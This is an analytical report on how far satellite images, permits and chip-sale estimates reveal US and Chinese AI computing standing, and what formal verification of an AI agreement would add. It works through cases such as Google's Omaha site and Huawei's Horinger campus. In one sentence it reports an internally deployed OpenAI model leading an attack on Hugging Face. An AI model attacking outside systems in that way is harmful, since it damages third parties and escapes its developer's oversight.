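# What Open Sources Reveal About National AI Standing, and What Verification Would Add

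## The claim that secrecy is already lost, and the terms needed to judge it

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would bind states to limit the AI systems that they and the companies on their soil build and use. Most proposals for such an agreement include verification, the procedures each party can use to check that the others are complying. Any agreement that mattered would have to include the United States and China. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, shows the two far ahead of every other country.

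The United States and China have started to talk about AI, though not about checking each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that they would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (super intelligence is Washington's current term for AI in general). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always have a part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* points out that the dialogue itself has no enforcement or verification mechanism.

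An old problem in arms control helps to explain the gap. The information a state collects to check a rival's compliance also helps it spy. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a state that wants to show it has not deployed a weapon at its military bases, but would have to reveal where the bases are, making them possible targets. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) describes the same problem in AI. An inspector who checks whether a training run (the long computation that produces a model) stayed under an agreed limit might also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work.

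A blunter version of the worry is that inspection would show who is ahead. Even people who want a deal take it seriously. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* would open nearly all AI research to the public under a US-China agreement. The project expects much of the American executive branch to oppose this, because governments are reluctant to give rivals information that could be used against them.

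The reply is that rivals can already tell where a country stands in AI. Satellites photograph data centers, customs offices record chip shipments, and anyone can test a released model. During the Manhattan Project, American officials kept the atomic bomb secret from most of Congress, but Soviet intelligence learned of it anyway. If AI is similarly hard to hide, an inspector would reveal little that rivals don't already know, and the objection is much weaker.

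Taken to its extreme, though, the reply also undermines the case for inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes the extreme case in a footnote: if every relevant activity were clearly visible from space and every state had satellites, nobody would need cooperative verification. The naval agreements of the early twentieth century came close to this, since governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval buildup. If secrecy about AI were wholly lost, inspection would expose no secrets, but it would also add no information. Inspection can be both useful and harmless only if some things are still hidden and governments can tolerate revealing them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) offers some evidence that they can, because nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities to international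 inspectors.

Daley makes two further points that the reply does not address. First, a leader that expects a large lead to become a lasting and decisive advantage has no reason to join a monitoring scheme, however much its rival has already worked out. Second, outside knowledge may make inspection data more revealing. Combined with power consumption, satellite images and hiring, even a bare report that a facility complied could indicate when a laboratory will finish its next model.

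### What "ahead" can mean

A country's standing in AI has seven parts: its total computing stock, its largest single site, its growth rate, its best released model, its best internal model, its research efficiency and its intentions. Outsiders' knowledge of these parts ranges from fairly good to almost none, so whether rivals can already tell where a country stands depends on which part they are trying to judge.

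The total computing stock is the sum of a country's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The estimate is by location, so China's share would not include chips that a Chinese company rents abroad. The largest single site shows how much computing power a country can concentrate in one place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The importance of a single site's size is debatable, since developers can train a model across several data centers. The growth rate shows where the stock is heading. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as Nvidia, the leading American chip designer,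 and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

Anyone with access to a country's best released model can compare it with a rival's. Analysts often express the result as a capability lag, the time one side takes to match a level of performance the other has already reached. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) put Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders.

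The best internal model is one that a developer has built, and may be using, but has not released. In April 2026, Lohn told the commission that China would have to steal Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, to find out what it could do. Anthropic had announced that the model had strong cybersecurity abilities but had not opened it to general use. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* describes a later case, in which a "research-only" OpenAI model deployed inside the company led an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Safety teams at rival laboratories had had no access to the OpenAI model.

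Research efficiency is how much ability a developer gets out of a given amount of computing, through better algorithms, better data and more skilled people. Two countries with identical chips could differ widely in it. It is also the part companies have most reason to guard, since, according to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, algorithmic advantages are an AI company's main protection from its competitors.

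The last term is intentions, or what a government means to do with what it has. *Verification for International AI Governance* excludes agreements about intentions from its scope, on the ground that a promise about a state of mind cannot be verified even in theory, although its observable consequences can.

An American official assessing China's computing stock can start from Epoch AI's 10% and argue about the margin of error. No such figure exists for what China's leaders want the computing for. Lohn thinks that China has a different goal from the United States. He says American companies chase the most capable system regardless of cost, while the Chinese aim for reach, with free models that are good enough for many uses. He warns against assuming that Beijing shares the American fixation on the frontier. But his own evidence is ambiguous. China blocks American AI services, and at the time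 of his testimony it had bought none of the American chips that Washington had recently cleared for sale. Chinese companies have also smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of controlled chips, and three American developers accuse China of training copies on the output of their models. A government hurrying to build the world's most powerful system might do all of this, and so might one that wanted cheap AI everywhere and no dependence on foreigners.

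### Three versions of the claim

"Everyone already knows who is ahead" can mean several things, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

The weak claim is that outsiders know the ranking, with the United States first and China second, and that no plausible error in their estimates would reverse it. Refuting this would require showing a realistic way for the order to be wrong on a quantity that matters, such as a hidden stock of chips big enough to close the gap or an unreleased Chinese model better than anything in America.

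The middle claim is that outsiders know the size of the gap, measured in multiples of computing power or months of lag. Before anyone can test this claim, someone has to decide how much error is acceptable, and no instrument can supply that figure. Daley gives an example from early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests and Washington was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not technical findings. Similarly, an estimate of China's chips that is accurate to within a factor of two might be good enough for a trade official but worryingly imprecise for a general.

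The strong claim is that nothing of strategic value remains hidden. A single good counterexample would refute it, and Lohn's remark about Mythos may be one.

Each version of the claim answers a different objection to inspection. The weak claim is enough for a government that fears only that inspectors would reveal its rank. If a government admits it is behind but wants to hide how far, only the middle claim or the strong one will persuade it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* describes the fear that inspectors would bring home knowledge of targets and weaknesses. That fear has little to do with rank, and only the strong claim would answer it. This is a problem for anyone who argues that secrecy is already lost, because the strong claim is the hardest of the three to believe.

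### Who knows what, and how

Open-source intelligence means conclusions drawn from lawfully available material, such as commercial satellite images, building permits, customs data, company filings and press reports. Epoch AI's estimates are an example, and anyone can read them.

National technical means are a state's own tools for watching another state without its help. In its older, narrower sense, the term covers remote tools such as spy satellites and signals interception. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extends it to energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers, since a state can also use these without the other side's consent. This list overlaps a good deal with what a civilian analyst does, but an intelligence agency has greater access. A civilian can buy a photograph of a data center, while an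 agency may also have stolen the local grid's records.

Formal verification means checking compliance through procedures that the parties have agreed to, such as declarations, inspections and monitoring devices. (In computer science, the phrase means mathematical proof that a program is correct.) It works on specific claims, and Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, describe turning AI governance goals into concrete claims that someone can check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers three such tasks: locating AI computing power, confirming that a known facility is not being used for a large training run, and confirming that a model's test results are authentic. Open-source analysts already work on the first, but outsiders have much less evidence for the other two. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*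 (2025) warns of the "large leap" between finding a data center and determining its use.

Most of the evidence that outsiders can discuss is public, whereas the argument is about what governments know. Public estimates connect the two by serving as a floor. A well-equipped state can buy the same images, read the same customs tables and download the same models as a civilian analyst, and then add whatever its satellites, intercepts and agents bring in. It should therefore know at least as much as the public does. (The floor is under the state's knowledge. It does not follow that the true number of chips is higher than the published one.)

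Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, give some support to the idea that the floor lies well below the ceiling. They ran 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which teams played governments and AI companies, and the theft of models or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. They also concluded that people with only public information probably have a limited or flawed picture of what is going on. Because these findings come from three facilitators' experience with a game, they are some evidence of how people expect states to behave, but weak evidence of how often real spies succeed.

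Public evidence is also an unreliable guide to the minimum a government knows. Agencies can neglect that evidence, disbelieve it, or fall for a deception. In the late 1950s, American estimates of the Soviet long-range missile force were far too high. A small state with no satellites and few spies may know only what the public knows.

The public record is better at supporting the claim that secrecy is already lost than at refuting it. A capable rival could almost certainly establish anything that civilians can establish from open sources, and it may or may not know what civilians fail to find.

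### Units, ranges and gaps

Chips differ too much for a simple count to be meaningful, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, usually measured as the peak number of 8-bit operations it can do per second. Ten thousand chips that each run at half the H100's rate equal 5,000 H100e. This measure ignores how memory, networking and software affect a chip's performance on real work, so it can overstate the usable capacity of a chip with a high peak speed. For a whole site, analysts often use IT power instead, which is the electrical capacity available to the computers, excluding cooling and other building loads.

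Estimates of hidden quantities come as ranges. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value, so a well-calibrated estimator should still miss about one time in ten. How much a wide range matters depends on the claim being judged. Diversion, the redirection of export-controlled chips from a declared buyer to a forbidden one, is a good test. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total of about 2 million H100e, with some 1.3 million from other sources. If those 1.3 million are held fixed, the smuggling range puts China's total between about 1.6 million and 2.9 million.

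This is a serious problem for the middle claim, since the gap between the two countries could be nearly twice as wide in one case as in the other. It barely affects the weak claim. Even if the records missed so much that China's share of the world's computing power were double the recorded 10%, the United States would still have more than three times as much.

Coverage is the share of the world's AI computing capacity that a database has located or attributed to an owner. If a database covers nearly everything and shows no giant site in some province, there probably is none. At 30% coverage, the same absence is very weak evidence. Coverage can also differ between countries, so a comparison between them may partly reflect where the analysts were able to look. Hidden capacity is whatever they have not found, including both chips that a sales record shows must exist somewhere and chips that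 nobody outside knows about.

A fact can be widely known without being common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose that American and Chinese intelligence have each privately arrived at the same figure for China's computing stock. Washington may still be unsure whether Beijing realizes how much Washington has found out, and it can hardly ask, because the question could expose its sources. Each side then has to plan around what the other might believe. A published estimate partly fixes this, though either government can still dismiss it as a think tank's guess. An official declaration, checked by inspectors in front of both parties, is much harder to disown. *Verification for International AI Governance* says that one purpose of verification is to let a compliant state demonstrate its compliance in an open, official and continuing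 way, which a spy satellite cannot do.

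## Estimating a data center's computing power from satellite images

Satellite images can show evidence of both the size of a country's largest AI site and how fast the country builds new ones. AI chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, which equipment outside the building has to remove. An analyst can measure that equipment to estimate how much power the computers draw, and from that, the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains every step and gives the formulas, so a reader can check which steps rest on photographs and which on assumptions.

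### Finding and recognizing a site

Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or somebody else's database, and only then looks for it in satellite images. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, the team searched images of Madison County until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data center the team had already identified in Indiana. Epoch AI also finds some sites by chance, as when a search for one of Meta's sites in New Albany, Ohio, turned up an Amazon site and a Microsoft site.

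Finding an unknown data center is much harder than measuring a known one. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst warns that the buildings may look too generic to identify without already knowing where they are. Satellite images are therefore better for measuring a known site than for showing that no others exist.

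Once the team has a candidate building, it looks for a combination of equipment that a warehouse or factory would not have. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, and they sit on the roof or along the walls. Backup generators are boxes without fans, in rows beside the building. There should also be a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States, a substation is usually an open gray slab covered in metal frames and cables. In China, it is often inside its own building, with cables coming out. If a large building has only trucks and loading bays around it, it is probably a warehouse.

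A data center's construction is easy to date from satellite images. The European Sentinel-2 satellite provides free, frequent images in which each pixel covers ten meters of ground, enough to show when a builder clears land or puts on a roof. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, which the Federation of American Scientists says cost from $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer.

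It is harder to tell when a finished building starts operating, because little changes outside when someone switches on the servers. Epoch AI's entry for one Google site, *Google Omaha* (2026), says the first building began operating on April 8, 2024, because by then the roof had been finished for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked complete for five. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but the date is inferred rather than observed.

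### From fans to chips

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher on the project, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team looks at cooling because it is a useful clue to a site's power, about which they often have little direct information. They can then use power to estimate computing capacity and cost.

To turn a photograph into megawatts, Epoch AI gathered the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model takes the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it occupies, and estimates how much heat the unit can remove. Then:

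IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is a correction for heat that doesn't come from the computers. Power supplies and lights also give off some, so a site needs more cooling than its IT power alone would require. The electricity that the whole site can draw is higher again:

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a particular site. The cooling overhead must be between 1 and the peak PUE.

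The next formula converts power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated consumption of one AI chip, which manufacturers publish. The server overhead is the power of the whole server divided by the power of its AI chips, so it accounts for other parts such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch AI combines the two overheads into a single factor of 1.74. Suppose a site with such servers has 100 MW of IT power and its chips draw 1,000 watts each. Each chip then accounts for 1,740 watts, and the site can power about 57,000 chips.

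The last step expresses those chips in H100-equivalents:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

The divisor is the H100's peak rate, which is half the number on Nvidia's data sheet. Nvidia's number is based on sparsity, a shortcut that skips calculations involving zeros, which most training runs don't use. Epoch AI also halves other chips' advertised speeds where necessary.

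Estimating a data center's computing power requires knowing the type of chip inside, which satellite images don't show. When a company hasn't disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from separate estimates of who bought which chips, assuming that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. It therefore assumes that a Google building opening in early 2026 contains a mixture of Google's two latest chips, and that a Microsoft building that opened by mid-2025 contains Nvidia B200s.

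The inference about which chips a building holds can affect the estimate more than anything visible in the image. Epoch AI gives each of the five existing and planned buildings at Google's Omaha site the same 79 MW of IT power, but its computing estimates vary tenfold solely because it assumes different chips. It estimates 40,000 H100e for the first building, 48,000 for the second and 111,000 for the third, and projects about 304,000 for the fourth and 401,000 for the fifth.

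Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still support broad estimates of a site's capacity. That seems right for power, but Heim and Pilz's doubts about identifying chip types still seem reasonable.

### The cooling towers at Omaha

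Omaha also provides the method's best public test. In a close-up of one building there, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

A permit document for the site lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute equal one "cooling tower ton", which removes 4,396 watts of heat. The towers' capacity is therefore 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW. The estimate from the photograph was within 1% of this figure.

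That is impressive, but it checks only the first step. With a cooling overhead of at most 1.2, 210.5 MW of cooling should serve at least 175 MW of computers, but Epoch AI lists only 79 MW for each building. There could be a good reason for the lower number, since Google may have installed much more cooling than its present computers need, and the estimate for the site also draws on regulatory filings. Still, someone using only the photograph and the formula would have put the building's IT power at more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

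The later links in the estimate also change. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Omaha's first two buildings had 65,000 H100e of computing power. By September its estimate for the same two buildings was 88,000, although no one had expanded them. The forecasts changed even more. In June the forecast for the whole site was 320,000 H100e in July 2027, and in September it was 904,000 in July 2028. A later opening date means newer chips, which do far more computing with the same electrical power.

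### Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a harder case and a more relevant one, since an American official would care more about Huawei's capacity than about Google's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks each building at the site. Huawei had announced the site, so finding it took no investigation.

Builders began clearing three separate zones at Huawei's Horinger data center in October 2023, after an official ceremony. The west and south zones later acquired the dense cooling that AI chips need, but the north zone did not, so the estimate excludes it. The case that the west and south zones are for AI also depends on documents. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, cite Huawei papers that describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models. They think the campus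 probably serves a variety of users.

By February 2025, Building 1, in the west, was structurally complete. Building 4, in the south, still lacked several cooling towers, and Buildings 2 and 5 were shells. An image from June 11, 2025, showed colored streaks on some of Building 1's fans. A satellite records different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade leaves a colored streak. The team took the streaks as a sign that the building was running.

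Building 4 took longer. In March 2026 water vapor was rising from Building 1's towers but not from Building 4's, and a crane still stood over Building 4. By May 12 the crane's work was over, the fans were turning and there were cars parked in front. Building 5 showed the same kind of fan movement on August 18. These are the running totals:

| Date | Building that entered service | Site's IT power | Site's computing capacity |
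|---|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| May 12, 2026 | Building 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| August 18, 2026 | Building 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
| December 22, 2026 (estimate) | Building 2 | 216 MW | 104,000 H100e |
| February 17, 2028 (estimate) | Building 6 | 351 MW | 141,000 H100e |

The first three dates come from images, so each building may have started some weeks earlier. The last two are forecasts. For Building 2, the local government announced a completion filing in September 2026, and the team allowed three more months for Huawei to install servers. For Building 6, the team averaged the time earlier buildings took with the time for a similar one at Huawei's Wuhu campus.

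The buildings, the fans and their movement are observations, but the estimate of 81,000 H100e also relies heavily on assumptions. One is that only about 76% of the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, are in use. Epoch AI takes this figure from a reported occupancy rate for the whole Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus, and applies it to every Huawei building. Huawei's newest AI halls could easily be fuller or emptier than the zone's average.

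Cottier and Bye put the campus's IT power capacity for AI at up to 286 MW. This assumption reduces that to 76%, or 217 MW, which is almost exactly the total in the table once Building 2 opens. If every rack in the three working buildings were full, their IT power would be about 224 MW instead of 170 MW and their computing capacity about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

The mix of chips is also an assumption. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of the Horinger research, reports roughly 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. By Huawei's own figures, a 910C has about 76% of an H100's performance (unrelated to the matching figure for rack occupancy), so the 910Cs alone equal about 80,000 H100e. The team estimated the mix from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay before the chips went into service.

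According to Xataka, two cross-checks on the power suggested 304 MW, based on the substation, and 230 MW, based on the backup generators. If these figures cover the same four buildings as the cooling estimate of 286 MW, they support it, since it falls between them, but they don't show which chips are inside. Xataka also cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. If the buildings contained those Nvidia chips instead, the same 170 MW would supply around 200,000 H100e, and the roofs would look the same. This is unlikely at a site that Huawei owns and has every reason to fill with its own products, but it would be a more serious worry at a site with a different owner.

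### What Horinger says about China's position

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7% of the size of Colossus 2, which fits the estimates for the two sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100e in July, compared with 81,000 for Horinger. If Horinger's racks were full, its share would rise to just under 10%.

China has larger sites than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly belonging to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, at 123,000 H100e and 221 MW. The June list puts Alibaba's Zhangbei site at 130,000 H100e. Comparing each country's largest site would therefore put China at 11% or 12% of the American figure, which is a better measure of national standing than 7%.

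The choice of site matters even more for growth. Horinger's projected 141,000 H100e in early 2028 would be about 4% of the 3.7 million that Epoch AI expects at Meta's Hyperion site by then, so by that measure China is falling further behind. But China is catching up if measured by Ulanqab, which is projected to reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027, about a fifth of the 2 million projected for Google's Goodnight site that October. These forecasts are often wrong. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2 in 2026, well above the figure in the June list.

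### How far off the estimates can be

According to the specifications of cooling products, a unit's true cooling capacity could be twice the model's estimate or half of it, depending on how the operator runs the unit, including how fast its fans turn. The errors Epoch AI has seen in practice are smaller. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity. In the other cases, where Epoch AI had some other figure to compare with, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

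That range somewhat understates the likely error. Some of the reference figures were estimates, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. More importantly, the errors were larger before the team adjusted the model using the same reference data, and a model usually does better on the cases used to adjust it than on new ones. A more useful figure, given in a footnote, is that an estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. For Horinger, estimated at 170 MW, that means a range of 121 to 238 MW, with about a one-in-five chance that the true figure is outside it.

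Some errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When the team applied its model for evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which also have fans on top but remove much less heat. The team caught the mistake because the estimate was so implausible. If the same mistake had only doubled the estimate, the team might have added it to the database without noticing.

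The model does not work for buildings without obvious outdoor fans. Amazon's standard design has none, yet a building of this type can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. Until then, a government could try to conceal a site's capacity by using a similar design.

Errors in these estimates can affect a comparison between countries. If the figure for Ulanqab were 1.4 times too low and the figure for Colossus 2 were 1.4 times too high, the Chinese site would have about 22% of the American one's capacity, instead of 11%. Errors of that size in opposite directions are unlikely, and even then the American site would clearly be larger. The images therefore support the weak claim fairly well, at least for the largest known sites. They support the middle claim less well, because it is hard to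 call the gap known when it could be ninefold or less than fivefold.

### When the images contradict the announcement

Satellite images can also be used to check companies' claims. The Federation of American Scientists tested this at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned a 100 MW data center with 20 halls. Khazna said on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this claim, showing the outline of the site and disturbed earth inside it.

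The satellite images support the next announcement less well. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 shows bare ground where part of the foundations should have been. A fast-moving building site can change a lot in 18 days, so that image alone doesn't disprove the claim. But metal frames were still going up in the images from late May and June, and looked close to finished only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." The study suggests that the announcement was either optimistic or strategically timed.

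Khazna's schedule slipped too. It had promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026. The images had already made the original date look doubtful. A rival relying on press releases would have counted the data center as working more than a year too early.

The federation's other case is the original Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) built. In 2024 the company received permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025, which the study calls a clear violation. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it obtained approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. The aerial photographs were taken from an airplane hired for the purpose, though according to the study a satellite could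 have revealed the extra turbines too.

Colossus was also a test of estimating power capacity from equipment on the ground. The local utility had published an annotated satellite image that listed one substation at 8 MW and a planned one at 150 MW. A third substation, which the utility had not labeled, looked about the same size as the 150 MW one. This suggested that it could supply about the same amount, and the utility's plans for another 150 MW supported the inference. Estimates from the cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from roughly 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

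One of the study's suggestions is to examine satellite images taken before the roof goes on. These may show how the builders have laid out the floor, and an analyst might use that layout to estimate the number of rows of racks. Images taken after the roof is finished can't show the floor, but analysts can still use archived images from before then.

### What thermal images add

Ordinary satellite images are better evidence of a site's capacity than of its current activity. Fans turn whether the racks are three-quarters full or completely full, and the parked cars at Horinger show only that people were at work. Thermal cameras record heat instead of reflected sunlight, so they can give more direct evidence of activity.

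Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to work out when a data center has started running and what kind of cooling and power equipment it has. Identifying the equipment more accurately could prevent another mistake like the one at Fairwater. However, a drone has to fly near the site, so a foreign analyst is unlikely to be able to use one in Inner Mongolia.

The company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. One of Omaha's 5.5-meter fans would be less than two pixels wide at that resolution, so counting fans would still require ordinary images. But the Federation of American Scientists expects that heat from the walls and roofs of data halls, from chillers and from substations could be visible. In principle, a series of thermal images could test the assumption about rack occupancy at Horinger, since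 half-empty halls ought to give off less heat than full ones. The study lists this as a subject for future research.

### From single sites to a country's total

The database doesn't contain every site, so even perfect estimates for the sites it lists would not give a country's total computing stock. To estimate the database's coverage, Epoch AI compares the computing capacity of its catalogued sites with a world total from its separate figures on chip sales. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that the catalogued sites held 46% of the world total, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

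Coverage rose from 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media, to 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, according to Epoch AI. Such a fast increase suggests that coverage was low at first at least as much because the team had not been looking for long as because of secrecy. More searching may still miss sites that are very small or well hidden.

The 46% is also a worldwide figure, and most of the sites in the database are American. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to correct the imbalance, but adding up the known sites could still exaggerate the American lead.

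SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its data to companies, has made a broader count of Chinese data centers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes more than 1,000 facilities in China with a total capacity of over 24 GW, against 56 GW in the United States at the end of 2026. It also reports that published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15. These totals include many data centers that do no AI work. By this count the United States has a little over twice China's capacity, but by Epoch AI's figures it has about seven times China's AI computing (72% of the world total against 10%). An analyst who could measure every building in both countries, but knew nothing about the chips inside, would therefore greatly underestimate the US lead in AI computing.

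## What permits, power contracts and procurement notices add

By the time construction of a data center starts, the developer has usually applied for permits, asked for a connection to the electricity grid and negotiated over taxes. These records can show how large the site should become, who owns it and when it should open, sometimes years before there is a building for satellites to photograph.

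### What each record discloses

In the United States, air-quality permits are among the most useful records. Data centers keep diesel generators for backup power, and the owner needs a permit for them because they pollute. According to Epoch AI's methodology, the permit documents give at least the number of generators and the power of each. Applications often include blueprints and the planned number of buildings too. If a permit lists 60 generators of 3 MW each, and the owner wants to keep everything running through a blackout, the site's peak demand is probably about 180 MW. But the owners of the largest AI sites increasingly install much less than full backup, so the same 60 generators could belong to a far bigger site.

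Gas turbines need an air permit too. Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that the developer Crusoe built for OpenAI, has turbines with an initial capacity of 360 MW, according to permit documents that Cleanview examined. The finished campus can draw nearly 1,200 MW, and Crusoe says most of its power comes from the grid. An estimate based on the turbines alone would therefore have missed more than two-thirds of the supply. Permits also show only what a company may install, and in Memphis xAI had more than twice as many turbines as it had permission for.

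Requests to connect to the grid can come earlier still. Abilene's first substation dates from 2022, two years before anyone cleared land for the first two buildings. A grid record from that time could have shown that a large customer was expected, but not that it would be OpenAI.

Power purchase contracts commit a buyer to take electricity from a particular plant, often for many years. They too can reveal a project early, but the size of the plant is a poor guide to the size of the data center. The same problem arises when a developer builds its own plants, as the Chinese company Envision is doing for its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* gives the wind farms' combined capacity as 420 MW and the expected load of the campus's first two phases as 240 MW. Wind turbines there produce about 35 to 40% of their capacity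 on average, so the farms should supply 147 to 168 MW, well under the load. An analyst who assumed that the load matched the wind farms' capacity would overestimate it by three-quarters.

Tax agreements, in which a local government lowers a developer's taxes in return for investment, are another early source, and Epoch AI used one for the Goodnight site in Texas. Building filings are better for dates. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses them alongside images. Abilene's second building looked unfinished on September 26, 2025, and finished on January 15, 2026. A state filing gave December 24 as the expected completion date for its interior, and Epoch AI adopted that date. The next filing was less reliable, giving a date of late March 2026 for Building 4, which probably opened about two months later.

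In China, the equivalent records are investment approvals from local governments and tenders for equipment. Some tenders are specific, such as one described in a report carried by LexisNexis, in which a company owned by Binhai county, in Jiangsu province, sought 48 servers containing 384 Nvidia H200 chips, with delivery by the end of the year. Others are harder to interpret. A tender in Urumqi, in the far west, described a hub of 20,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). The hub would equal about 10,000 H100e if those are 8-bit operations, or about 20,000 if they are 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the speed.

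American records are generally easier to use. Epoch AI lists regulatory filings among its evidence for Abilene and Google's Omaha site, but not for Huawei's Horinger campus or the VNET campus in Ulanqab. A Chinese analyst studying America can therefore check satellite images against permits more often than an American studying China. Inspection would probably reveal less about the United States than about China, at least about the size of known sites.

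### Six estimates for Abilene

Abilene has eight buildings, and Epoch AI had six sources for the total power capacity of each. Some were direct reports of capacity, and others were calculations from the cooling equipment or the chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW per building gives 1.18 GW for the whole campus, near the bottom of the range of 1.1 to 1.5 GW. The site's two substations support that choice. They are rated at 200 MW and 1 GW, which together come to 150 MW for each of the eight buildings.

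Independent sources matter because each kind of evidence tends to be wrong for different reasons. A permit may describe a plan that the developer has since changed. Cooling equipment may include spare capacity, and a company may round its numbers up to impress investors. Suppose six estimates are each typically off by 20%. If their errors are unrelated, the average will typically be off by about 8% (20 divided by the square root of six), but averaging doesn't help if all six come from the same press release.

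A precise source can still mislead when used alone. The permit for Omaha's cooling towers is exact, but an estimate based only on it would put the computers' power at more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

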